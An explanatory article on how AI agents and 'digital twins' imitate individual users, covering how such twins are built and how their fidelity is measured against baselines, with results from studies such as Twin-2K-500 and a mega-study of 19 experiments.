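# How faithfully AI agents can impersonate their individual users

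## What it means for an agent to stand in for its user

A twin is a language model given data about one real person and told to respond as that person would. Researchers also call it a "digital twin" or "simulation". Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of Circle, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, built one with Anthropic's model Claude, and it now talks to Circle's employees in his place. He used his podcast interviews, published writing and internal company communications, according to The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Allaire first used the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to help him with drafts. Impressed by how well it captured his way of thinking and writing, he opened it to the whole company of more than 1,000 people so that they could talk to it before bringing something to him.

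The program may have been the same in both uses, but the check on it was different. When it drafted for Allaire, he knew what he would have said and could correct it. An employee asks it what Allaire would think of a plan because they don't know, so they can't correct its answer in the same way. A twin's fidelity is how closely its answers, words or choices match those of the person. In this case, the evidence of fidelity is Allaire's own good opinion of the twin.

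Many more people have a personal agent, a program that reads mail, sends messages and makes purchases through the accounts its user connects. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). About a quarter of the people who created one use it daily, according to Meta's October earnings call (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its rival agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots users come from the more than 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT (송, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, 2026), but that figure does not show how many use Dots.

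### Standing in and acting for

An agent stands in for the person it represents, its principal, when it does what the principal would do. It acts for its principal when it serves the principal's interests, which may require something the principal would never have done. Michael Fell draws the same distinction in a study of agents that represent people. Most of what Muse and Dots do is not impersonation.

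An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows how acting for a user can differ from imitating her. A user bought a television a few weeks ago, and the price has since dropped by $300. The Dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Suppose this user has never asked a shop for money back, finds doing so embarrassing, and would have let the matter go. An agent acting for her would get the $300, while a faithful twin would leave the money with the shop. Both would have done their job properly, so a test on which one scores well would give the other a lower score.

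The gap is more awkward when someone dealing with the agent wants to learn about the principal. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) raises the prospect of candidates sending a twin to their first interview. A candidate who always undersells himself would benefit from a twin that doesn't, but the recruiter wants to know what he is like, and a twin that comes across better than he does misleads her. The recruiter is a third party, meaning anyone other than the principal who deals with the agent. Circle's employees are also third parties, as is the buyer when Meta's agent sells a keyboard.

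Companies promise both acting for users and standing in for them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", which is acting for the user. OpenAI offers Dots that "get things done your way", which leans towards standing in. In use, the two overlap. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of the journalist Casey Newton's account, reports that his Dot turned down a radio show that clashed with his schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. Turning down the show was sensible given his calendar, but Newton might have chosen to reschedule his other commitment instead.

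An agent can avoid some of this guessing by asking the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse only proposes an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. When the user decides, the agent doesn't need to predict the decision. But Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people who must approve every small thing start approving by reflex, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before. The agent still has to settle many details of those tasks, such as how warm to make a reply or which of two free afternoons to offer, by guessing what the user would want. In making these guesses it stands in for the user, even if nobody set out to build a twin.

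### What there is to copy

An agent might copy a person's opinions and choices, the way they express themselves, or how they would judge new situations. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Opinions and choices are the easiest to check, because the person and the agent can answer the same survey or choose from the same products, and anyone can compare the results. Manner of expression covers vocabulary, length, tone and, for some products, voice and face. An agent can imitate these without reproducing any of the person's opinions. The Star reported that a marketing executive at the storage company Wasabi used a video avatar to address the sales team in Tokyo in Japanese. Such an avatar reproduces her appearance, but someone still has to decide what it will say.

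Allaire's employees want judgement of new situations, which is the hardest of these to verify because the record contains no answer to compare it with. The New York Times reporter had this problem with Lennybot, the double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky. When the reporter asked for advice on a hypothetical peanut brittle company, the bot asked, in a voice much like Rachitsky's, who the target customer was. The reporter said children, and the bot argued that the real target was their parents. The advice is decent, and the voice makes it easy to assume that Rachitsky would have given it, but nothing in the exchange shows whether he would have or whether any competent chatbot would.

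Some doubles don't need most of this. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail and hospitality advisory firm, sells a chatbot version of himself for $30 a month that discusses some of the firm's research, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Subscribers could get their money's worth even if it barely resembled him. A double also can't supply everything people want from a person. Lou Shipley, a lecturer at Harvard Business School with more than 500 students a year, offered his double for student meetings and found that the students "actually want to meet me".

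### How a twin is built

Building a twin starts with a record of the person, and the kind of record limits what the twin can get right. In interviews, people explain themselves at length, but only on the subjects the interviewer raises. Survey answers are easy to compare across people but narrow. Chat logs and other writing show how someone puts things to particular readers on particular occasions. Allaire's material is mostly of this last kind, and his podcast interviews record what he is willing to say in public as a chief executive.

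Personal agents add another kind of record, stored memory, which doesn't require anyone to sit down and answer questions. It consists of notes the agent keeps from earlier conversations and connected accounts. The software selects what goes into these notes, and they can be hard to correct. For example, 송 reported that users cannot delete a Dot's memories one at a time.

The simplest way to use the record is to put it in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it replies. This description of the person is called the persona, and it may be a few demographic facts or the full transcript of an interview. An instruction to answer as this person follows, and then the question. The model itself doesn't change, so the same model can be another person's twin when given a different persona. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and the persona shifts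 them. For example, a persona that describes a retired nurse who has left two churches makes some answers about religion more likely and others less likely. If $d$ is the persona, $q$ the question and $r$ a reply, the twin draws its reply from $p(r \mid d, q)$, while a model with no persona draws from $p(r \mid q)$.

Many personal agents already keep a text roughly like this. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK describes the "soul file" (often named soul.md, claude.md or agents.md), which sets out an agent's character, its values, and the actions it needs permission to take. Such a file usually describes the agent, and it makes the agent a twin only if it describes the user.

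A person's records can be too long to fit in a prompt. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, trained his double on about two million words. With that much material, it is common to retrieve only the parts relevant to the question. The software cuts the record into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar content get similar numbers. It converts the incoming question in the same way, finds the passages nearest to it and adds them to the prompt. This works well when the person has written about the subject. If they never discussed it, the software finds only loosely related passages, and the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about people in general. Retrieval is therefore weakest on new situations, where Allaire's employees would most like to have his judgement.

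Fine-tuning instead trains the model further, changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer collects pairs of a situation $s$ and the person's actual response $r$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the average of $-\log p_\theta(r \mid s)$, which makes the real responses more probable. The likeness then no longer depends on what fits in the prompt, but one person seldom produces enough text to train on.

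*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from the simulation company Semilattice, gets around the shortage by pooling text from many people. The subjects were small merchants who take card payments in person. Dahiya began with "seed" individuals who had left plenty of public text. A network learned to place two samples of one author's writing close together and samples from different authors far apart, and Dahiya used it to assign every text in the collection to the nearest seed. Each of the 420 resulting clusters got its own adapter, a set of about 260 million extra weights trained on top of a model with 12 billion weights. Before answering, the model generates a short trace of the feelings the question might stir in the person. Each adapter has learned from everyone in its cluster, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a likeness of one individual.

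Developers can also steer a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To make a model blunter, for instance, an engineer runs it on a set of blunt replies and a set of tactful ones, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the tactful average from the blunt one to get a direction $v$. The engineer then adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$ as the model writes, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The output should get blunter as $\alpha$ grows, though too large an $\alpha$ tends to spoil the text. Steering suits general dispositions like bluntness, but it is poorly suited to conveying specific facts, such as a user's promise to her sister not to sell the house.

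### The assistant underneath

Whichever method builders choose, they usually start with a model that companies have trained to be a helpful assistant. The model is first trained on an enormous body of text by all sorts of people, which lets it continue a rude letter as readily as a kind one. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. People tend to prefer polite, thorough and agreeable answers, so the model comes to produce them whoever is asking. Dahiya's paper concludes that "a better assistant is a worse human simulator", arguing that this training sharply reduces the diversity of a model's output.

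A persona can counter these habits only where it includes relevant details. Suppose it records that a man distrusts his landlord but not how he writes to him. The man would send four words with no greeting, but the agent may well write three courteous paragraphs expressing distrust. A persona with few details also makes stereotyping more likely. If it gives only an age, a sex and an occupation, the model has to fill in the rest from what its training text contained about people of that description, and much of that text was written by people who don't fit it.

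A model's habits affect more than tone. When Dahiya used a model to turn merchants' public writing into survey questions, most of the questions on agreement scales were worded so that the merchant would agree. Dahiya therefore included every question with a non-neutral answer twice, once framed positively and once negatively. Dahiya also shuffled the order of the answer options during training, because a model's answers can shift with the order and wording of a question even when the persona stays the same. Such a shift comes from the model rather than the person, but it can't be detected from a single answer.

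An assistant's habits influence all the twins built on it in the same way, so the twins differ from one another less than the people they represent do. This is called under-dispersion, and it is hard to spot in a single conversation. Allaire's employees talk to only one bot, Allaire's, so they cannot see how much of its good sense would also appear in someone else's bot.

When an agent acts for its user, the same habits may be harmless or even helpful. A tenant might be glad that her agent writes to the landlord more politely than she would. But if the letter is sent as her own and the landlord reads its politeness as a sign of how she feels about the rent, it misrepresents her.

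## How likeness to one person is measured

In most tests of a twin, researchers collect a record of a person, hold back some of the person's answers, build the twin from the rest and ask it the questions whose answers they held back. They can then compare the twin's answers with the person's in several ways, some of which give a high score even to a predictor that has no information about the person.

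### Matches and near misses

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which the twin chooses the same option as the person. It suits questions whose options have no order, such as which religion someone belongs to. On a scale from 1 to 7 it is harsh, because a twin that answers 5 when the person answers 6 does no better than one that answers 1. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, ran 19 studies on people and their twins and gave credit for near misses. They defined accuracy as

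$$1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute difference}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If the person answers 6 on the 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 4, the difference is 2 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

Even random answers score well above zero on this measure, with a score of 0.629 in the studies by Peng and colleagues. If people's answers are spread evenly across a scale, always predicting the midpoint scores 0.75, because the average distance from the midpoint is a quarter of the range. The score also depends on the range chosen. An error of 20 dollars gives an accuracy of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 100 dollars, and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1,000 dollars.

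People don't always repeat their own answers, so it seems unfair to expect a twin to match them every time. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by retest consistency, the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults and measured retest consistency by asking each person the same questions again two weeks later.

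Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and 90% give the same answer when asked again. A predictor that answers yes for everybody is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 divided by 0.90, or 0.89. This predictor uses no information about any individual, but describing it as "89% as accurate as people are about themselves" would suggest a close likeness to each person.

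A twin's score means little without a baseline such as the always-yes predictor. A twin that scores 82% on the same question has covered only 2 of the 10 points between the baseline and people's own consistency, even though its normalised accuracy is 0.91. On the General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues used, the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so always guessing the most common answer would give a normalised accuracy of about 0.75.

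Researchers have often not compared a model's predictions with the item mean, the average human answer to each question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as substitutes for human respondents. Of the 52 empirical papers that used models' predictions of human answers, only six compared them with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well predicting the item mean for everybody would have done.

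These baselines require other people's answers to the same question, which a twin doesn't get. They can't be used on a brand-new question, so they are a poor guide to which method a company should buy, but they are still a good check on whether a score reflects any knowledge of the individual. Peng and colleagues also used baselines that need no human answers. They gave the same model either only a person's demographic facts or an empty persona with no facts. Because the model is the same, any gain over the empty persona comes from the person's record.

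### Correlation across questions and across people

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Researchers can correlate a twin's answers with its user's across many questions, or correlate twins' answers to one question with their users' across many people. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose a woman rates, from 0 to 100, how much she values clean drinking water, likes her job and enjoys going to the dentist. The average answers are 95, 60 and 10, and hers are 90, 70 and 20. Someone who had never met her could predict the averages and achieve a correlation of 0.99 with her answers. The averages would correlate about as strongly with nearly anyone's answers, because nearly everyone rates clean water above going to the dentist.

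When the correlation is calculated across people, knowing the average answer doesn't help. If a predictor gives everyone 60 for liking their job, its predictions don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Adding 10 points to every prediction doesn't change the correlation. To score reliably above zero, a predictor must give higher numbers to the people who answer higher.

Park and colleagues report both kinds for five economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to give, send or contribute. Across each person's five choices, twins correlated with their humans at 0.45 to 0.57, depending on how the researchers had built them. Across people within a game, the correlations averaged between 0.02 and 0.11. Park and colleagues write that the higher figure "largely rewards knowing which games elicit larger amounts". *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*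 (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports a similar gap for several other models. Correlations across one person's answers were medium to large. Most of those across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

Correlation across people doesn't show whether twins' answers are too high or too low overall. If every twin spends exactly 50 dollars more than its human would, the correlation is still a perfect 1. Accuracy would reflect this error, but it can miss improvements that correlation detects. On one outcome in the studies by Peng and colleagues, a measure of feeling a lack of control, twins built from a full record were much better at reproducing differences between people than twins built from demographic facts. The correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

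### Handing each prediction to the wrong person

A more direct check is to shuffle the predictions. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena rate how likely they would be to complain about a bad restaurant meal, from 0 to 100. Ruth answers 75, Omar 40 and Lena 65, and their twins predict exactly those numbers. The shuffle then assigns Lena's 65 to Ruth, Ruth's 75 to Omar and Omar's 40 to Lena. The average prediction is still 60 and the spread is unchanged, so the shuffled predictions would work just as well for a restaurant chain that wanted only the average. But they now miss by 10, 35 and 25 points, and the correlation across the three people drops from 1 to −0.5. With many people and repeated shuffling, the correlation settles around zero.

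The range-based accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.77. Every prediction belongs to somebody else, and the score still looks respectable.

Ahn and colleagues ran this test 10,000 times on twins from the studies by Peng and colleagues. They first subtracted the item mean from each answer and each prediction, so that a twin got no credit for predicting the usual answer to a question. They then squared the correlation between the remainders. The result was 4.44% when each twin was matched to the right person, and never above 0.036% when the matches were shuffled. The twins therefore contained a little information about the particular people they represented.

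Digital twins can match an experiment's average effect without reproducing the differences between individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalysed a framing task, which tests whether the wording of a choice changes what people choose. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, which is fairly close. The researchers then subtracted each group's average to test whether the twins' answers reproduced who within a group answered higher or lower than the rest, and found a correlation of 0.003 between the twins' answers and people's.

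For questions with a few fixed options, a statistic called Cohen's kappa builds the shuffle into the score:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_s}{1 - p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_s$ is the rate expected after shuffling. On the question that 80% of people answer with yes, the always-yes predictor agrees with 80% of people before and after the shuffle, so its kappa is zero. A set of twins might instead answer yes for 80% of people and match 78% of people's actual answers. After shuffling they would match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, which gives a kappa of 0.31. These twins' answers reflect something about individuals, even though they are less accurate than always answering yes. The twins that Ahn and colleagues shuffled were in much the same position, since predicting the item mean for everybody was slightly more accurate than using the twins.

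### The parts of an answer

Shuffling shows whether a prediction depends on the individual. It doesn't show what the twin has learned about him. For that, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general habit + person-by-item signal + noise

A person's deviation from the item mean has three parts. General habit is the person's tendency to answer high or low on everything. The person-by-item signal is the stable part specific to one question. Noise is the part that would change if the researcher asked again on another day.

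Suppose that Ruth, Omar and Lena's settled answers, the ones they would give without noise, are 75, 40 and 65. A researcher also asks them how likely they would be to lend money to a friend. All the numbers below are invented.

| Person | Question | Item mean | General habit | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Answer | Answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Complain | 60 | +10 | +5 | +10 | 85 | 65 |
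| Omar | Complain | 60 | 0 | −20 | +4 | 44 | 36 |
| Lena | Complain | 60 | −10 | +15 | −14 | 51 | 79 |
| Ruth | Lend | 40 | +10 | −5 | −12 | 33 | 57 |
| Omar | Lend | 40 | 0 | +20 | +8 | 68 | 52 |
| Lena | Lend | 40 | −10 | −15 | +4 | 19 | 11 |

Omar's answers to the two questions are neither high nor low on average, so his general habit is zero. A predictor that used only the item means and each person's habit would give him 60 for complaining and 40 for lending. His settled answers are the reverse, 40 for complaining and 60 for lending. He puts up with the meal and lends his friend the money, but an agent that relied on those predictions would be more likely to send back the dish and turn down the friend.

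A person's general habits are relatively easy to learn because answers to almost any set of questions reveal some of them. The person-by-item signal is harder to learn because the record has to contain information relevant to that particular question.

### Why researchers ask twice

Nobody can read the columns of that table off a single answer. Lena first answers 51 for complaining, nine points below the average, and a researcher who stopped there would put her down as someone who seldom complains. Asked again, she answers 79. The two answers average 65, which is her settled answer. (They do so exactly because the numbers are invented; real noise doesn't cancel so neatly.)

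With real data, researchers work from how closely the two sets of deviations agree over many people and questions. If the noise on one day is unrelated to the noise on another, only the stable part can make the two sets resemble each other. The correlation between them is then

$$r = \frac{\text{stable variance}}{\text{stable variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

A retest correlation of 0.64 would mean that 64% of the variation in deviations is stable and 36% is noise. The correlation was 0.61 in the survey data that Ahn and colleagues used, where the two occasions were about four weeks apart. A person's average stable deviation over many questions is their general habit, and the rest of the stable part is person-by-item signal.

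On exact matches, an ideal twin could score higher than the person's own retest consistency. Both of the person's answers contain noise, while the twin would give the settled answer every time. In the earlier yes/no example, people repeat their answer 90% of the time. If everyone gives their settled answer with the same probability $p$ on each occasion, their two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.90 when $p$ is about 0.95. A twin that always gave the settled answer would therefore score about 95%, for a normalised accuracy of 1.05.

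For a correlation across people, the limit is the square root of the retest correlation. This is a standard result in the theory of psychological tests, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to ratings of images. If the retest correlation is 0.64, a perfect twin could reach 0.80. Squaring the limit gives the retest correlation, so Ahn and colleagues could use the retest correlation as the ceiling for their squared measure. The limit is lower if the twin's answers also vary from one run to the next, but that variation tends to be small. When Park and colleagues ran twins of 200 people a second time, the twins repeated at least 95% of their survey answers, while the people themselves repeated 80%.

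The benchmark also depends on how long researchers wait before asking the same questions again. People may remember their answers after an hour, while after two years some will have changed their minds, which the formula counts as noise. On 108 of 131 survey questions, participants in the study by Park and colleagues were more consistent over two weeks than estimates from panels interviewed two years apart would suggest. The same twin would therefore score higher against the two-year benchmark. Dividing by the benchmark can also fail when researchers measure error instead of accuracy, because someone who repeats every answer exactly has a retest error of zero.

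### What the scores leave out

All these measures need answers on a common scale or from a common list of options. Peng and colleagues left open-ended price estimates out of their accuracy score because a price has no natural upper limit. Ahn and colleagues kept 49 of the 126 items in one dataset for their main analysis, excluding open numeric estimates and unordered categories, among others. But naming a price is a large part of what Meta's agent does when it sells a keyboard for its user.

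Likeness is even harder to measure in free text. A tenant who writes to her landlord twice about the same leak won't write the same letter, so her second letter would fail an exact-match test against her first. Researchers instead compare features of the text, such as its vocabulary or the attitudes it expresses. When Zhang and Ma had AI twins write in English and Chinese, a fuller record brought the twins closer to the content of what people wrote, but differences remained in language and in what was peculiar to each writer.

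Likeness is also harder to measure in actions, because each action changes what comes next. A twin that gets the third question of a survey wrong still receives the fourth, but an agent that accepts the first offer for the keyboard never sees a second, so nobody can check whether its user would have held out for more.

An average also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose one agent handles 1,000 messages and departs from what its user would have written in 50 of them, always in the greeting. Another agent handles 1,000 messages and departs in only one, but in that message it gives notice on its user's flat. The second agent scores 99.9% and the first 95%, even though the second agent's mistake is more serious. A short test would probably miss that mistake. If it occurs at random once in 1,000 cases, a test of 150 questions, the number on which Park and colleagues based their survey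 score, has an 86% chance of missing it. Even a perfect score on all 150 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of 1 in 50.

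## Agents built from survey answers and tested on new questions

Park and colleagues built their twins from two-hour interviews and have not published the transcripts. Researchers at Columbia University instead asked people hundreds of survey questions and released the answers so that anyone could rebuild the twins and test them again. Because several teams have done so, much of the evidence on twins now comes from the same 2,000 or so Americans.

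### Twin-2K-500

*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset, Twin-2K-500. It holds the answers of 2,058 people to more than 500 questions. The survey took each person nearly two and a half hours, spread over four waves in early 2025. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning and knowledge, and economic preferences. The team held back 88 other questions to test the twins. Of these, 48 came from classic experiments on errors of judgement, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a given product at a given price. The team repeated all 88 in the fourth wave to measure how consistently people answer them.

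To make each twin, the researchers put the rest of the person's answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. The twins answered the 88 questions with 71.7% accuracy, while people repeated their own answers with 81.7% accuracy. The ratio of the two, 88%, is the figure others usually quote. But random answers scored 59.2%, which gives 72% by the same calculation. The team also tried other models, prompt formats and summaries of the record, and the twins' accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 71.9%.

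### Nineteen new studies

Many of the held-back questions came from famous experiments, and accounts of those experiments may have been in a language model's training data. A larger group, including most of the same researchers, therefore invited the participants back to answer mostly new questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the results in their mega-study, later titled *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Science Advances published the results in 2026. The 19 studies had 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job or share a particular article. The researchers registered the outcomes before collecting the data. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with the person's full record, about 128,000 characters, in its prompt.

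| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| An empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers about someone's character, abilities and preferences to a persona with 14 demographic facts raised its accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be due to chance, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics answer 3 for both, and twins built from full records answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins built from full records put the two people in the right order.

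A correlation of 0.197 is still low. Squared, it is about 0.04, so the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The twins weren't very good at estimating averages either. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate is about the error you would get from surveying ten people.

The correlations were higher for cognitive questions and for questions about dealing with technology, conflict, helping others and personality. They were lower for politics and for questions where one answer looks more respectable than another. An agent may therefore give the respectable answer when its user would not.

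### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions, one of which they call insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes (94%), the twins' answers varied less than people's. A full-record twin's answers were also closer, on average, to those of the same model with an empty persona than to those of the person it represented. With every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distances were 0.175 and 0.252.

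The twins' answers were closer still, at a distance of 0.132, to those of the versions built from demographic facts alone, which the researchers take as a sign of stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, describes such a twin as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. The distances are weaker evidence than they look, because the same model produced both sets of answers and would make some of the same mistakes with any persona. The twins' lack of any gain in accuracy over the demographic versions is better evidence. But when Ahn and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that twins built from the full record explained 4.44% of people's deviations from the item mean, compared with 2.19% for those built from demographic facts.

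The twins were also less accurate for some groups of people than for others, which the researchers call representation bias. They trained a statistical model to predict a twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, then compared groups while holding the other characteristics constant. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance.

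The researchers suggest that the gap between moderates and everyone else arises because the underlying model's training text contains more writing by some groups than by others. The gap may also arise because cautious predictions are never far from the answers of someone near the middle of a scale. Because the comparison used accuracy, it can't show whether a twin reflects a moderate person well or just gives the model's usual answer, which happens to be close to that person's.

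The twins' answers also differed from their humans' in consistent directions, which Peng and colleagues call ideological biases. Twins were more likely than their humans to think that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Toubia and colleagues had found larger gaps in the original data. About 45% of people supported increased deportations of those staying in the United States illegally, compared with 26% of their twins, even though each twin's prompt stated the person's party and political ideology. About 45% of people also said they would refuse a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of twins.

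The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. On a Twin-2K-500 question about how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer, 54, compared with about 10% of the people. In a task about betting on uncertain outcomes, the twins always chose the best strategy, while people chose it about 30% of the time. Twins like these will be closer to people who know more and reason more carefully, which may explain some of the gap in accuracy between education levels.

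Well-known human biases were an exception. In the mega-study, twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. This is probably because the model's training text described the classic experiment and its result. Well-known experiments are therefore a poor test of a twin, because it can reproduce the published finding without reflecting anything about the person.

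### Losing to the average answer

The mega-study's comparisons didn't include the item-mean baseline. Ahn and colleagues added it for four datasets by averaging other participants' answers. They used the predictions or models that the original researchers had released.

| Data | Twins' accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Share of deviations that the twins explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study (GPT-4.1) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
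| Twin-2K-500 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 US election survey (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments (fine-tuned Qwen2.5) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The baseline is more accurate in every row. The twins explain deviations best in the election survey, but almost entirely because of two of its four questions. They explain 21% of the variation in political ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

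It may seem odd that a twin with some information about a person does worse than a predictor with none. A little algebra shows how it happens. Suppose that the twins' average answer is correct, that their answers vary $k$ times as much as people's, and that the correlation between the two is $r$. Then

$$\frac{\text{twins' mean squared error}}{\text{item mean's mean squared error}} = 1 + k^2 - 2kr$$

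The twins beat the item mean only if $k$ is less than $2r$. In the mega-study, the best version of the twins had a correlation of about 0.23 and varied about 0.63 times as much as people did, which gives a ratio of about 1.11. They needed to vary less than 0.46 times as much as people to beat the item mean. Their answers contained so little information about individuals that they varied too much to meet this threshold, even though they already varied too little to resemble a real population.

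A forecaster can deal with this by moving every estimate towards the average, but an agent often can't because it has to make a definite choice, such as whether to accept an invitation.

### What the twins miss

Ahn and colleagues use the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to estimate that 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable and the rest is noise. A perfect twin could explain all of the stable part. The actual twins explain only 5.3% of the total variance, which is about 9% of the stable part.

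A general habit of answering high or low accounts for only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 are person-by-item signal. Twins recovered about a third of the general habit and about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that signal. (A single earlier answer contains noise too, which is why the figure isn't closer to 100%.)

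The average of a tenth combines very different results for two groups of questions. Ten questions asked whether the participant supported various policies. The person-by-item signal made up 55.7% of the variance in deviations on these questions, and the twins recovered 13.4 points of it, or about a quarter. On another 29 questions, from tasks unrelated to policy, the signal was almost as large, at 49.7%, but the twins recovered only 0.4 points. People's own earlier answers recovered 25.6 points on the same 29 questions, so random answering doesn't explain the twins' poor result.

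The record included each person's party, ideology and religion, which are quite useful for predicting whether someone supports a policy but much less useful for predicting how the same person responds to a gamble or a medical risk. The participants also estimated how many Americans supported each of the ten policies. The twins recovered only 1.5 points on these estimates. A twin can therefore predict its user's own opinion of a policy fairly well but predict poorly how many Americans she thinks support it.

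This seems to conflict with the mega-study, where correlations were lower in politics. But a person's party doesn't determine their answer to every political question. For example, one of the mega-study's political studies asked how people view someone who donates to both parties.

### The record and the model

Poor recovery could mean that the records lack the relevant information or that the model fails to use it. To find out how well the records could predict the deviations, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of many inputs while keeping the weights small. For each question, they trained the regression on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' deviations. It explained 15.4% of the variation in deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the twins, and 9.0%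 in the mega-study, compared with 4.4%.

The regression had an advantage over the twins because it learned from other people's answers to the question. Its score still shows that the records contain information the twins didn't use. It also shows that the records are limited, since even the regression's 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable variance.

Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison with XGBoost, another statistical method, which combines many small decision trees. They trained it on answers from up to 650 participants, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation matched that of a model trained on about 180 people. This is the study's most favourable result for the twins, since a researcher would have to survey about 180 people on a new question to rank everyone else equally well. On accuracy, the twins matched a model trained on only about 75 people.

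Replacing the language model helped little, and newer, more capable models didn't always make better twins. On the mega-study questions, GPT-5 explained 2.2% of the variation in deviations, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1% and DeepSeek 3.4%. GPT-4.1 explained 3.1% at its default temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, and 4.4% at a temperature of zero. Changing the temperature made about as much difference as changing the model. All of these models predate 2026, and stronger ones released since then might do better.

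The length of the record also mattered little. The twins performed about as well when Peng and colleagues replaced the full record with a summary a tenth as long. The summary gave scores, such as how a person's extraversion ranked against other people's, instead of the answers behind them.

### Why the interview twins look better

Park and colleagues reported that their interview twins were 85% as accurate on the General Social Survey as people were at repeating their own answers. Twin-2K-500's figure was 88%, yet the same kind of twin did poorly in the mega-study. Scoring explains much of this apparent contradiction. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the Twin-2K-500 evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%. Twins could therefore score high on that measure while distinguishing poorly between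 people, and the mega-study's correlations showed that they did distinguish poorly.

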